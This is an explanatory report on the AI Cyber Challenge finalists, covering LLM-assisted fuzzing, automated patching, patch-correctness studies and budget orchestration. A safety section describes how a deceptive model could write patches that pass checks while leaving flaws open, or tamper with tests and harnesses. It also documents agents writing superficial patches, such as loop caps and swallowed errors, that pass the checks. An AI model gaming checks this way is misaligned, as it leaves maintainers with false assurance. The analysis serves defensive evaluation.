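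FuzzingBrain's makers later added more fuzzing. Aktagon's *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a successor with one fuzzer that explores continuously and another that targets code that models flagged as suspicious. The successor reportedly found 36 of 40 flaws from the final, presumably the 40 in C. Its makers also changed how its models worked, so the extra fuzzing may account for only part of the improvement.

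### What fuzzing could find alone

Zhang and colleagues tested separately how many of the planted flaws needed anything beyond parallel fuzzing. They ran a fuzzer from Atlantis, without a language model, on every harness that could reach a planted flaw. Each harness had 16 processor cores for up to six hours. They repeated the test three times and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

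| | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing alone | Found only by the finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 |

The researchers made the fuzzer's job easier in one important way by choosing the right harnesses in advance. Finalists had to divide their resources among as many as 55 harnesses in a project, most of which led to no planted flaw. But the finalists had more computing power in total, and up to 12 hours for a full scan.

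The score in C was high partly because the organisers deliberately made some flaws easy for a fuzzer to find, including most of those in Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd (a collection of core Linux programs). Those three projects contained 21 of the 40 flaws in C. In Java, the default seeds were worse, and many of the flaws made a program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques, including a simple patching agent, would have finished in the top three. This implies that the finalists often broke down, and that their scores greatly understate what some of their more advanced techniques could do.

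Of the 22 flaws that only the finalists found, 15 were in delta challenges, which is half of the flaws planted there. The other 7 were among the 33 planted in full scans. A model could read the proposed change and write an input aimed at it, while the plain fuzzer made no use of the change. In some of these cases the program determined which function to call at run time, so the route to the changed code was not obvious from the source.

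### A flaw behind compressed data

A 455-line change to PDFBox introduced one of these flaws, a command injection, which lets an input run commands on the computer. An input had to get through zlib compression to reach the flaw.

Compression is a serious obstacle for a fuzzer because altering one byte of compressed data usually garbles much of what follows or makes decompression fail. The fuzzer might need to change one letter of the original text, but it has no simple way to do that by editing the compressed data.

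A model can avoid having to work out compressed bytes itself by writing a script that creates the necessary text, compresses it with Python's zlib module and puts the result in a PDF. The model still has to recognise that the program expects compressed data.

Triggering other flaws required understanding different kinds of input. One in curl needed a message in which each item began with its type and length. Another, in a Java library for Microsoft Office files, needed a valid spreadsheet. To reach several flaws in a Java compression library, an input had to get past text patterns, encoded web addresses or arithmetic checks. In 2016, Driller had trouble with a similar obstacle, a command that had to arrive with a matching hash, which a script can easily calculate.

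### Easy flaws that finalists missed

The finalists also missed flaws that the plain fuzzer found. DARPA's total of 54 implies that only two of the fuzzer's 34 flaws were missed by all seven systems, but many more were missed by some of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses mainly to practical problems rather than weak methods.

Wireshark produced 47 harnesses of about 455 megabytes each, which filled some systems' disks or memory. The PDFBox challenges downloaded their own copy of the Java fuzzer, so the modified versions that teams had installed did not run. One flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems tested it only once and discarded a valid PoV because it caused no crash.

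An integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d appeared only with a sanitizer that checks for undefined behaviour, not with the more common memory sanitizer. Buttercup was the only system to handle it correctly. In shadowsocks, five separate overflows occurred in the same function. Systems that grouped crashes by function treated the five as one bug and submitted too few PoVs.

A better language model might not have fixed any of these problems. An agent that could investigate its own failures might have detected a full disk or rerun an input that behaved inconsistently, but a conventional program could have done the same if its developers had anticipated the problem.

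### Flaws that nobody found

Both the finalists and the plain fuzzer missed seven planted flaws. Two of these were in curl and required the input to pass through calculations used in cryptography. One involved AES encryption and Base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and the other involved scrambling data by shifting and combining bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to repeated model errors and suggest that models need other tools to check such calculations.

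Scripts solved the compression problem but not these other problems. A script performs whatever calculation the model specifies, so it does not help if the model gets the calculation wrong. The harness then reports only that the input failed, which may not show which step was wrong.

One PDFBox harness could reach six planted flaws, four that made the program take too long and two that used up its memory. Once a fuzzer triggered the easiest one, it kept running into the same delay and could not explore further. Crashes usually show where a program failed, but these delays looked much alike, so systems also had trouble telling the flaws apart. A system could have patched the first flaw and kept searching, but none tried this. Across the whole project, four of the nine planted flaws were not triggered by any finalist.

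### How much credit do the models deserve?

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the 22 additional flaws to language models. Parallel fuzzing with shared seeds could not explain the improvement, because nearly every finalist already used it. Most teams found flaws that the plain fuzzer missed, but only a few had improved their fuzzers in ways that did not involve models. The clearest evidence is FuzzingBrain, which used only parallel fuzzing and models and found several of these flaws.

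The argument is convincing for flaws like the one behind compressed data, where more random changes would probably have helped little. It is less certain for the total of 22, because some finalists had better seeds from earlier projects, improved Java sanitizers or symbolic execution, any of which might have led to a flaw without a model. Differences in computing time could also explain a few of the 22.

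FuzzingBrain's models found flaws that fuzzing missed, even though they worked in a loop with a fixed order and strict limits. Their knowledge was useful without much autonomy, which supports Drexler's view that better components can improve a bounded service without making it an open-ended agent. A more autonomous system might still have found more flaws.

The contest's records are not enough to determine how much each technique contributed. Teams chose which logs to upload, and the logs did not always preserve the order of events. Even complete logs would leave some cases unclear. For example, if a model generates an input that fails to crash a program, and a fuzzer then crashes it by changing one byte of that input, both contributed to the discovery. Mayhem's figures from 2016 had the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues did not rerun the finalists' systems with the models switched off,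 which would have measured the models' contribution much more directly.

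## How were patches made, and what do the tests on them prove?

A proof of vulnerability (PoV) proves that a flaw exists, because anyone can run it and watch the program fail. Passing tests are weaker evidence that a patch is correct. They show that certain inputs no longer trigger the flaw and that the tested functions still work, but other inputs may still trigger it, and the patch may have broken untested functions.

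In the image example, the PoV declares a title of 500 bytes and the buffer holds 64. No competent programmer would write a patch that rejected only files declaring exactly 500 bytes, but it would pass the same tests as the correct patch, because it would stop the PoV and ordinary files would still open. It would also leave 65,470 other lengths that overflow the buffer.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes such checks as "complete but not sound". A correct patch passes them, but a patch that leaves the flaw reachable by another route can also pass. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the automatic checks, and "correct" only if it removes the underlying mistake and breaks nothing else.

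### The patch loop

The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge all made patches in roughly the same way, according to Zhang and colleagues.

1. Find the root cause. A sanitizer's report shows where the program failed, which may be far from the mistake. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell had separate components for this step.
2. Write a patch. A language model reads the report and the relevant code, then edits the source.
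3. Build the patched program.
4. Rerun the PoVs.
5. Run the project's own tests. Only BugBuster skipped this step.
6. If a check fails, send the result back to the model and try again.
7. Remove duplicates and submit the patch.

MultiRetrieval, one of several patching agents in Atlantis, ran a simple version of this loop. According to Kim and colleagues, its model could ask for more code or write a patch. A separate program then built and tested the patch and returned the result, for example that it did not compile or that the PoV still worked. The model chose what to read and what to change, but the loop ended only when a patch passed or after ten evaluations.

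Builds could be slow, at about eight minutes for Wireshark, so some systems saved time on the checks. Atlantis and FuzzingBrain tested draft patches against a single PoV and used more PoVs only before submission. Artiphishell was stricter, fuzzing each patched program for five minutes and asking a model whether the patch was superficial or easy to bypass.

Atlantis also used its patches to recognise duplicate PoVs. If a new PoV failed to crash an already patched program, Atlantis assumed that it triggered the same flaw the patch had fixed. This was quick, but it depended on the quality of the earlier patch. A patch that suppressed every error in a function would make different flaws look like one.

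### Testing patches with rivals' PoVs

The organisers tested each patch against their own PoVs and those of every team. PoVs from seven systems made a harder test than PoVs from one, because a single system's fuzzer might always reach a flaw by the same route. Reviewers then inspected the patches by hand.

This gave teams a reason to submit more PoVs than they needed to prove a flaw, and duplicate PoVs carried no accuracy penalty. Trail of Bits describes how Buttercup chose PoVs that might break other teams' patches.

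Cross-team testing could also confirm a fix for a flaw that a system had never triggered. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Atlantis's patching component, gives an example from shadowsocks, where a function recognised the words "true", "false" and "null". Before reading each word, the function checked that enough text remained, but each check was off by one, so it could read a byte past the end. Atlantis had a PoV only for "true", but its patch corrected all three checks, fixing three planted flaws.

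If a system's patches overlapped, the organisers credited the smallest set that fixed all the flaws and counted the rest as inaccurate. When they had a choice, they preferred patches that fixed fewer flaws, to reward precise repairs.

The combined PoVs still covered only the routes that somebody had found. A maintainer outside the contest would usually have even fewer PoVs, perhaps just the one that came with the patch.

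### How often are plausible patches wrong?

Zhang and colleagues tested two simple agents, MultiRetrieval and Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent Claude Code, on all 63 planted flaws. They gave each agent a PoV and a sanitizer report for every flaw, so neither had to find the flaws itself. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and had three runs per flaw. Two reviewers then spent a total of two person-weeks examining the patches that built, stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests.

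The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 plausible patches from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from MultiRetrieval. This lowered the share of flaws counted as fixed from 84 to 52 per cent for Claude Code and from 90 to 49 per cent for MultiRetrieval. The automatic checks alone therefore overstated both agents' success and ranked them in the wrong order.

Several of the rejected patches were for flaws that made a program run too long, including two infinite loops in PDFBox. A common mistake was to put a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. In a simplified example, a document contains a chain of objects, each giving the location of the next, and the program follows the chain until it reaches an object with no successor. In a malicious file, the last object points back to the first, so the program never stops and the harness reports a timeout.

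The agent adds a counter that ends the loop after 10,000 steps. The program now finishes quickly, so the PoV no longer works. The project's tests use short documents that never reach the limit, so they pass as well.

But the program still cannot detect a circular chain. It processes the same objects thousands of times and then continues with a result full of repeats. If an attacker can put one circular chain inside another, 10,000 steps may become 100 million. The program also drops the last 2,000 objects from a valid document with 12,000, without warning. A correct patch would record which objects the program had visited and stop at the first repeat.

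Atlantis wrote a patch of that kind during the final, for a zero-day in PDFBox. PDFBox looked up some of a page's settings by checking the page's parent, then the parent's parent, and a file with circular links could keep it going forever. The patch kept a list of visited nodes. Apart from one blank line, it was identical to the fix that PDFBox's maintainers adopted. They adopted theirs after Atlantis had produced its patch, so the match may not be independent confirmation.

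Other rejected patches in the laboratory test changed what the program did. One stopped a crash in the image library libavif but produced the wrong colours at the edges, because the colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels. Another, for a Java compression library, rewrote symbolic links (files that point to other files) instead of only checking where they led. The functional tests missed both errors.

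The finalists' more elaborate systems correctly patched 16 flaws that neither simple agent could, but all of them failed to fix nine that at least one simple agent fixed. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of those failures to missing PoVs, heavy workloads and system-wide crashes.

### Do newer models write better patches?

Later studies have used newer models, but they measure different things. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) has one agent attack a program and another repair it, across 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects. The attacker writes a PoV, and the patcher changes the program until that PoV fails. The attacker then looks for another way to trigger the same flaw. Each new PoV becomes a permanent test, and the process runs for up to four rounds.

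In 41 per cent of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the attacker got past a patch that had blocked the original PoV. The rate ranged from 31 to 47 per cent across four models from different developers. These figures may be somewhat high, because the system did not automatically check whether a new PoV was different from the original or the same one in another form.

A high rate of successful attacks does not necessarily mean bad patches either, because the same model wrote the patches and attacked them. GLM 5.2 had the highest rate but also produced the best final patches. It may have been a better attacker, which gave its patcher more flaws to fix.

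The researchers tested the final patches against attacks that the agents had never seen, all of which the official fixes blocked. Patches that Haiku wrote in one pass, without a PoV, blocked 78.1 per cent of these attacks on average. After the contest between attacker and patcher, the patches blocked 84.7 per cent, and the mean cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09.

Two reviewers also examined the patches that had passed the automatic checks. They rejected one of Haiku's 99 patches and 26 of GPT-5.6-luna's 92. Haiku's result looks far better than that of the 2025 laboratory test, but the reviews had different aims. These reviewers looked for side effects, weakened security and tampering with tests, without access to the hidden attacks. Of the 98 Haiku patches they accepted, 76 blocked every hidden attack, so human review was also an incomplete check.

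Human programmers also write incomplete patches. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe one in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A file in an archive could have a name such as "../escape.txt", which placed it outside the intended folder. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that each file's full path began with the folder's path. This stopped the reported attack, but if the folder was /tmp/x/target, an attacker could still write to a neighbouring folder with a path such as /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f, which begins with the same characters. The maintainers did not fix this until 2025, when they required a separator after the folder's name.

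The four models in this study were not among the strongest available by late 2026, so the best current systems may make fewer mistakes. But the results show that, even with models newer than those in the contest, stopping one PoV remained weak evidence that a patch was a complete repair.

### Accuracy in the final

The finalists' patch accuracy varied widely. The table combines Zhang and colleagues' figures with some of the checks each system used.

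| System | Patches counted | Accurate | Accuracy | PoVs tested before submission | Calculated a smallest set of patches | Could patch without a PoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 37 | 31 | 83.8% | All | Yes | No |
| Buttercup | 24 | 19 | 79.2% | Up to 15 per sanitizer | Yes | No |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 20 | 31.7% | All | No | Yes |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% | Up to 5 | No | Yes |
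| Artiphishell | 11 | 11 | 100% | Up to 20 per flaw | Yes | No |
| BugBuster | 4 | 3 | 75.0% | All | Yes | No |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | One | No | Yes |

Redundant patches also counted as inaccurate, so a low figure does not always mean that the patches failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that testing against several PoVs, fuzzing after the patch and having a model reflect on failures helped the more accurate systems. Testing against several PoVs was not enough to ensure accuracy, because RoboDuck tested its patches against all of its own PoVs and had an accuracy of only 31.7 per cent.

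Removing overlapping patches fits the results better as an explanation. The four systems that calculated the smallest set of patches needed to cover their PoVs all reached at least 75 per cent, while the other three reached at most 34 per cent. But those three were also the only ones that could submit patches without a PoV, so the table doesn't show which explanation is right. BugBuster and Lacrosse submitted too few patches for their percentages to mean much.

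Artiphishell's perfect score rests on only 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues credit both its strict filtering and the particular flaws it happened to patch. Atlantis made six inaccurate submissions but fixed nearly three times as many flaws as Artiphishell, which scored better under the contest's rules.

### Patches without a PoV

Some flaws are easy to recognise but hard to trigger. A model may detect a missing length check in code that an input can reach only through several layers of encryption. RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse could submit a patch for such a flaw without a PoV of their own, and the organisers could test the patch with another team's. Outside the contest there might be no PoV, and the maintainer would have to judge the patch by reading the code.

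All three systems delayed these patches. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes, FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse submitted its patches 30 minutes before the deadline. Team Atlanta had built the same ability into Atlantis but turned it off before the final to avoid accuracy penalties.

According to Trail of Bits, Theori also limited RoboDuck to two patches without a PoV for each one that a PoV had confirmed. The risk was modest, since two wrong patches on top of three accurate submissions lowered a system's score on a challenge by about 2.6 per cent. The same loss on every challenge would have reduced RoboDuck's total by about 6 points.

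It actually lost 16.3, because its errors came in bursts on a few challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it wrote patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. About 21 of its 55 counted PoVs were also inaccurate, so patches without a PoV can explain only part of the penalty.

### PatchIsland

Team Atlanta's patching system, PatchIsland, combined several agents that used different models and methods, including the team's own, such as MultiRetrieval, and two open-source ones, Aider and SWE-agent. A coordinator received each PoV, checked whether an earlier patch already blocked it, and passed the rest to four workers. Each worker tried its agents in turn, and PatchIsland took the first patch that passed the checks, whichever worker produced it.

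A race of this kind favours fast agents, some of which fixed crashes by deleting a function or returning from it early. The team therefore first ran the agents it considered most reliable. It also staggered agents that used the same model provider, so that one provider's usage limits would not stop them all.

The Atlantis report argues that even incomplete checks make a group of unreliable agents useful, because only one of them has to produce a valid patch. This approach works better for PoVs, where the harness rejects every wrong attempt, than for patches. Suppose that on one flaw an agent writes a correct patch 30 per cent of the time, a wrong one that passes the checks 20 per cent of the time, and one that fails them 50 per cent of the time. If the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will almost certainly pass. But the first patch to pass has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong,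 however many attempts the system allows.

This problem is worse for harder flaws. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of producing a correct patch and a 10 per cent chance of producing a wrong one that passes the tests, an agent that keeps trying will still end up with a patch that passes, but that patch will be wrong ten times out of eleven.

After the contest, the PatchIsland team inspected 42 of its patches. One of the 28 patches for planted flaws was wrong, compared with 10 of the 14 for flaws the organisers had not planted. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to functional tests, which the organisers had prepared only for the planted flaws. The sample is small, but the gap is large. The flaws that were not planted may also have been harder to repair.

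One of the wrong patches was for a Java program that crashed while reading JSON, a common text format for data. PatchIsland wrapped the call to the JSON reader in code that caught the error and returned nothing. This stopped the crash but left the bug in the reader, and the rest of the program now received an empty result instead of an error. DECREE had ruled out a similar trick in 2016.

Using several agents added little to what some agents achieved alone. On a set of 92 flaws from the contest, PatchIsland, which uses several agents, produced plausible patches for 84. MultiRetrieval and another agent, Prism, each matched that number alone when given five attempts. The team's five main agents together covered 87.

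The variety was more useful for keeping the system running. During the final, one agent failed because its code-navigation tool did not start, and another reached a provider's usage limit, but others took over. The coordinator had no backup, so when a broken link among systemd's files stopped it from starting work on that project, three flaws were left unpatched.

### What a check does for safety

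A reliable check lets people use output from a source they do not trust. If an input crashes the program, the flaw is real, whether the input came from a fuzzer, an unreliable model or a malicious one. Designers can therefore let a model choose its own steps without relying on its explanation of what it did, as long as a separate check determines whether it succeeded.

This protection is only partial for patches. The agents in the laboratory test were not known to be deceptive, yet more than a third of their plausible patches were wrong. A deceptive model could block the known PoVs but leave another route open, as the plexus-utils maintainers did by accident. Hidden tests, an attacking agent and human review would make this harder, but none would rule it out. Checking the patch also does not limit what the model does while writing it, so the system still needs restrictions on files, networks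 and spending.

The system that produces a patch must also be unable to influence the check on it. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes one set of early experiments that repaired the interpreter for PHP, a programming language. The patched interpreter helped judge its own tests, so a faulty patch could have affected its own results.

Later systems guard against this. Atlantis rejected any patch that altered a harness. P2Patch restores a PoV if the patcher changes it, and restores the program's code if the attacker weakens it. It also treats a timeout or a failed build as inconclusive, because otherwise a patcher could appear to block an attack by breaking the test.

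*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes an additional check, in which the PoV must work on the original program, fail after the patch and work again once the system removes the patch. This makes it less likely that the PoV failed for a reason unrelated to the patch. All 23 patches in the study passed, though the researchers caution that this does not measure general correctness. They also did not rerun the tests, so the results depend on the accuracy of the agent's own record of the test output.

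## What decided where the computing time and money went?

The orchestrator of a cyber reasoning system decides which jobs run and how much time and money each one gets. A fuzzer works on one harness and a patching agent on one crash, so neither has the information to determine whether its processor time would be more useful elsewhere. Only the orchestrator has information about every target and can move resources between them. If the system as a whole pursues a goal, that goal is therefore most likely to be found in the orchestrator. In the best-documented systems from both contests, however, the orchestrator mostly applied priorities and percentages that people had set in advance.

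### Mechanical Phish's job queue

Mechanical Phish, Shellphish's system in the 2016 final, ran on 64 machines. Its small components could communicate only through a shared database, Farnsworth, which held the target programs, crashes, PoVs and patches.

Every analysis tool had a "creator", code that searched the database and proposed jobs for that tool, each with a priority. The scheduler, Meister, sorted the jobs by priority and started them in that order until the machines had no spare processor time or memory. If a more important job then appeared, Meister killed less important ones to make room. The team had written the rules for the priorities in advance. For example, an attempt to turn a crash into an exploit ranked lower if the crash was unreliable or if the program had left the game.

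Another component, Scriba, compared the test results for finished PoVs and patches and decided which to submit and when. Ambassador, the only component that could communicate with DARPA's interface, submitted them.

Meister had information about the widest range of work, but it compared jobs by priority number rather than by points. Mechanical Phish lost points throughout the final because of its rule of patching everything, and the published design included no way for Meister to connect the score to the jobs it was starting.

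The team worried more about crashes. Meister stored no records of its own, so if it crashed, a new copy could continue from the database without disturbing running jobs. Losing the database would have ended the game, so the team kept copies on five machines, and a monitor could switch to another copy if the main one failed.

These precautions did not protect against mistakes in the code. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15. One cause of the shortfall was a stray check that rejected any target made up of several programs. The team blames the other missing exploits on scheduling faults that it had not identified. Another bug made the system download all the recorded network traffic again every minute. The job soon exceeded its time limit, and Mechanical Phish got no information from its opponents' attacks after round 15. It also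 started jobs too slowly to keep all its machines busy. The team had put off joining the components together until the last minute.

### Atlantis's fixed shares

In the 2025 final, each team had to spread its $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of model credits over up to eight challenges at once. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the code of all seven finalists and notes that a system without spending controls can use more than $1,000 of model credits an hour. At that rate, the credits would have lasted about 50 of the final's 143 hours.

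Atlantis started a separate manager for each challenge, on machines reserved for that challenge. The manager divided the remaining money by the number of challenges still to come. Kim and colleagues report that Atlantis set aside $500 of model credits for judging alerts over the whole contest. It gave 25 per cent of the rest to patching, 37.5 per cent to a bug finder that handled both C and Java, and 37.5 per cent to one that specialised in one of those languages.

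With 55 expected challenges, Atlantis would have allotted $900 to the first, including $225 for patching and $337.50 for each bug finder. If it had spent only $500 on that challenge, it would have allotted about $907 to the next.

Team Atlanta reserved a fifth of its computing budget for running costs. The rest paid for about 1,500 processor cores for each full scan and 3,000 for each delta scan. A delta scan lasted half as long, so both got the same total, 18,000 core-hours. The number of harnesses affected how a manager used its share, but the formula did not estimate how likely a challenge was to yield points. Atlantis therefore did little to shift resources between targets. Allocating the budget by expected points might have moved money from a project that seemed to have no flaws to one that seemed to have many.

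### When a limit was reached

Each of Atlantis's modules had its own key to the model service, with a spending cap, so a module that used up its credits could not use another's. Several of Atlantis's builders later applied the same idea in OSS-CRS, a framework for running the contest's systems on ordinary computers. Chin and colleagues describe a gateway that handles every model request and rejects any that would exceed the budget.

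Model providers also limited how much text a customer could process per minute, and Atlantis divided that allowance among its modules too. Team Atlanta reported that Atlantis hit token limits, exhausted quotas and unexplained outages during the rehearsals. The team then built ways to handle each problem.

A system could lose points because of its time limits. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw so that it could keep up with dozens of challenges. For one flaw in Wireshark, building the program took most of that time. One of Atlantis's patching agents later fixed the same flaw in the laboratory, when it ran alone.

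The bug finder for C, Atlantis-C, divided its time into 20-minute slices. At the start of each slice, its scheduler took as many fuzzing jobs from a queue as it had machines. When the queue was empty, the scheduler refilled it at random, favoring high-priority jobs, but every job with a priority above zero eventually got a turn. If the fastest fuzzer crashed more than ten times in one slice, the scheduler replaced it with a more stable one. If that one also failed, the scheduler used the standard fuzzer, which was the slowest and most reliable of the three.

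The bug finder for both languages instead gave each harness its own machines. Team Atlanta chose opposite methods so that a fault in one would be unlikely to stop the other.

### Did a language model control any of this?

Language models set some priorities, but the published descriptions don't show them setting budgets. Chin and colleagues found that every team had written its own code to track spending, enforce limits and choose between models, and they mention no system in which a language model divided the money.

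Atlantis-C came closest to giving a model control over computing time. In a delta scan, a language-model agent read the proposed change, picked a few places in the code that seemed worth testing and gave each a priority. Program-analysis tools then worked out which harnesses could reach those places, and the scheduler stopped running the others. When a harness could reach one place but not another, the model's priorities determined which place mattered more. Without these priorities, the scheduler could have stopped every harness because of conflicting results.

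The model's output could therefore shift computing time from one harness to another within a challenge, but it could not move money between challenges, extend a deadline or determine when the system had done enough. The rankings of suspected bugs in RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain had a similarly limited effect, since they influenced which code each system examined next.

### Many components or few

Artiphishell, Shellphish's 2025 system, had 53 components. The team wrote its own orchestration platform, which launched each one when there was work for it and passed results between them. Lacrosse coordinated fuzzing, patching and analysis with a task distributor written in the programming language Lisp.

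Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory during the final and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues report that the system then did almost nothing except produce more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw. Shellphish had prepared for this kind of failure in 2016 by designing Meister so that a new copy could take over.

The number of components in a system did not reliably predict whether it kept working. Chin and colleagues counted the software packages that each team built separately, and found 53 in Artiphishell, at least 14 in Buttercup, at least nine in Atlantis and one in RoboDuck. Buttercup and RoboDuck stalled, while Atlantis kept scoring to the end.

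### What the teams spent

Zhang and colleagues give each team's spending. The costs per point are from Trail of Bits, except for Lacrosse's, which follows from its total and its score. (Trail of Bits gives Lacrosse a total of $7,200, but its own figures for computing and models add up to about $7,700.)

| System | Computing | Models | Total | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | $263 |
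| Buttercup | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | $181 |
| RoboDuck | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | $151 |
| FuzzingBrain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | $490 |
| Artiphishell | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | $425 |
| BugBuster | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | $379 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | $813 |

No team came close to spending its whole allowance, and together the teams used about 38 per cent of the $945,000 available. Team Atlanta designed its system to use its full allowance, but still left $11,100 of its computing budget and $20,600 of its model credits unspent.

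Trail of Bits presents Buttercup's $181 per point as a sign of efficiency, which may be partly true because Buttercup used cheaper models than Atlantis. But Buttercup and RoboDuck stopped scoring partway through, and a stalled system probably spends less, so their low costs are weak evidence of what a full week of work would have cost.

Spending on models was also a poor predictor of success at finding bugs. BugBuster spent only $1,100 on models and had the second-highest PoV score. Artiphishell's low spending may have been accidental, because Shellphish later reported that it had misconfigured the model budget.

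Team Atlanta planned to spend about $21,900 on Anthropic's models and $20,100 on OpenAI's for its system, Atlantis, but spent $20,000 and $6,600 respectively. An orchestrator that detected the difference might have moved the unspent credits to the models in greater demand, although nobody knows whether that would have found more flaws.

### The systems that stopped

Atlantis scored in all seven phases of the final. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on, but Buttercup's score levelled off after phase three and RoboDuck's after phase four.

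Zhang and colleagues suspect that Wireshark, which arrived in phase three, triggered both failures. They estimate a system needed about a terabyte of disk space for the compiled files, roughly 47 times the size of a single build. RoboDuck may have made matters worse by not cleaning up, since its logs show it was still running language models on phase-one challenges during phase three. These explanations are uncertain because the logs are incomplete.

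The three practice rounds contained 2, 15 and 30 challenges, and the final had more than 50. In their paper on Atlantis's patching component, Kim and colleagues warn that without human help, any fault could halt the whole system.

Atlantis also failed silently on both challenges built from Apache POI, the Java library for Office files, sending only routine signals that it was still running. Those two challenges contained seven of the 23 Java flaws. But each challenge had its own manager and machines, which presumably helped keep the failure from spreading to others.

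Team Atlanta also found a serious bug hours before the submission deadline. Atlantis was meant to leave harnesses unpatched, and it recognised them by "fuzz" in a file's path. In the last test, the team saw that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in every project's name, which would have made Atlantis skip every patch. No project in the final had such a name. If they had, and the team had missed the bug, Atlantis would have lost all its patch points and nearly all its bundle points, finishing sixth with about 86 points.

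### How much did stability decide?

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to stability, but their list of planted flaws suggests this needs some qualification. Of the 63 flaws, 47 were in the first two phases, seven were in phase three and only nine came after that. A perfect result on those nine would have been worth about 108 points, plus a few for alerts. Buttercup finished 173 points behind Atlantis, so the stoppage after phase three cannot explain the whole gap. Buttercup must also have fallen behind earlier, either because it was already failing on Wireshark or because Atlantis was better at finding and fixing flaws.

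A rough calculation supports their other conclusion, that reliable basic techniques would have earned a place in the top three. Suppose that a system finds the 34 flaws that plain fuzzing found in the laboratory, correctly patches 18 of them, which matches Claude Code's success rate across all 63 flaws, and submits everything a quarter of the way through the time allowed. Each patched flaw earns 10.5 points and each of the other 16 earns 1.75, for a total of 217, slightly more than the 210.7 that RoboDuck scored in third place. Wrong patches would lower the total, while alerts and zero-days would raise it. The estimate may also be too high because the laboratory fuzzer had the advantage of working only on the right harnesses.

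The estimate is rough, but the result is striking for a system with no advanced bug finding or clever planning. The contest required little planning, because planning matters most when resources are scarce and every team finished with money left over. The systems ran short of disk space and memory instead. Simple rules, such as deleting the files of finished challenges and restarting a scheduler that has stopped, might have prevented much of the damage. A maintainer with $500 to spend on several projects would face harder choices, so a system that could judge which project deserved the money might be more useful there.

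A language model might have made a better orchestrator. Zhang and colleagues note that no team tried using one to make its system more robust in general. A model monitoring the logs might have detected that Atlantis was producing nothing on Apache POI and looked for the cause. But to fix the problem, it would have needed permission to restart machines and change settings, and a mistake with that access could have stopped work on every challenge.

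## Were the finalists fixed pipelines or open-ended agents?

In the 2025 finalists, ordinary code divided the money and started the jobs. Any open-ended agent behavior occurred within individual jobs, where Trail of Bits' Buttercup and Theori's RoboDuck gave language models very different amounts of freedom.

### One bug in Buttercup

Suppose the final had included the invented image program, which overflows a 64-byte buffer when a file declares a longer title. Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) and the team's conference talk, *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), describe how Buttercup would handle such a bug. Each step below begins with what chose that step, either code or a model.

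1. Code: Buttercup builds the program with and without sanitizers, and fuzzers sample its harnesses in short runs.
2. Model: A language model chooses which parts of the source to look up, then writes a script that produces an image with the rare marker.
3. Code: A fuzzer mutates that image until the program crashes, and Buttercup stores the input as a PoV.
4. Code: Buttercup compares the crash's stack trace (the list of functions that were running at the time) with earlier ones. If the crash looks new, it goes to the patcher.
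5. Model: Inside the patcher, one agent requests whatever functions and types seem relevant, and another diagnoses the missing length check.
6. Code: The diagnosis goes to an agent that plans the repair, then to one that returns the old lines with their replacements.
7. Code: Buttercup builds the patched program, replays the PoV and its duplicates, and runs the project's tests.
8. Model: If something fails, a model decides how to resolve the error.
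9. Code: If everything passes, Buttercup submits the patch.

The patcher contains seven agents, but code passes the work between them, and the talk describes the flow of data as "(mostly) deterministic". An agent in this sense may do no more than write a diagnosis and pass it on. Models had more freedom in a separate task, where they searched the code for bugs and tested their own hypotheses. The talk lists this task as the most expensive of the input-writing tasks.

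### One bug in RoboDuck

Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) presents logs from practice and test runs. In one run, RoboDuck worked on an accidental bug in FreeRDP, a free program for controlling a computer remotely. A calculation on the client's monitor settings could produce a number too large for its variable. The static analysis tool Infer had reported little more than the function, the line and the type of error.

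RoboDuck filtered such reports before its PoV agents started work, because Infer's false-alarm rate is about 99.9 per cent (Theori, 2025). A single model call scored each report for about $0.001, and an agent then examined the top fifth for about $0.50 each, up to a budget cap. For 10,000 reports, this would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 if the agent examined every report.

1. Code: RoboDuck starts three agents in parallel, each with a different model.
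2. Model: The agent asks a sub-agent, a second model loop with a narrower job, to explain the bug.
3. Model: It asks which harnesses can reach the faulty function.
4. Model: It requests an input encoder, a Python function that turns meaningful values into the bytes a harness expects.
5. Model: It judges the network message too complicated to build by hand and looks for a test case to alter, without success.
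6. Model: It tries a minimal input to see what happens.
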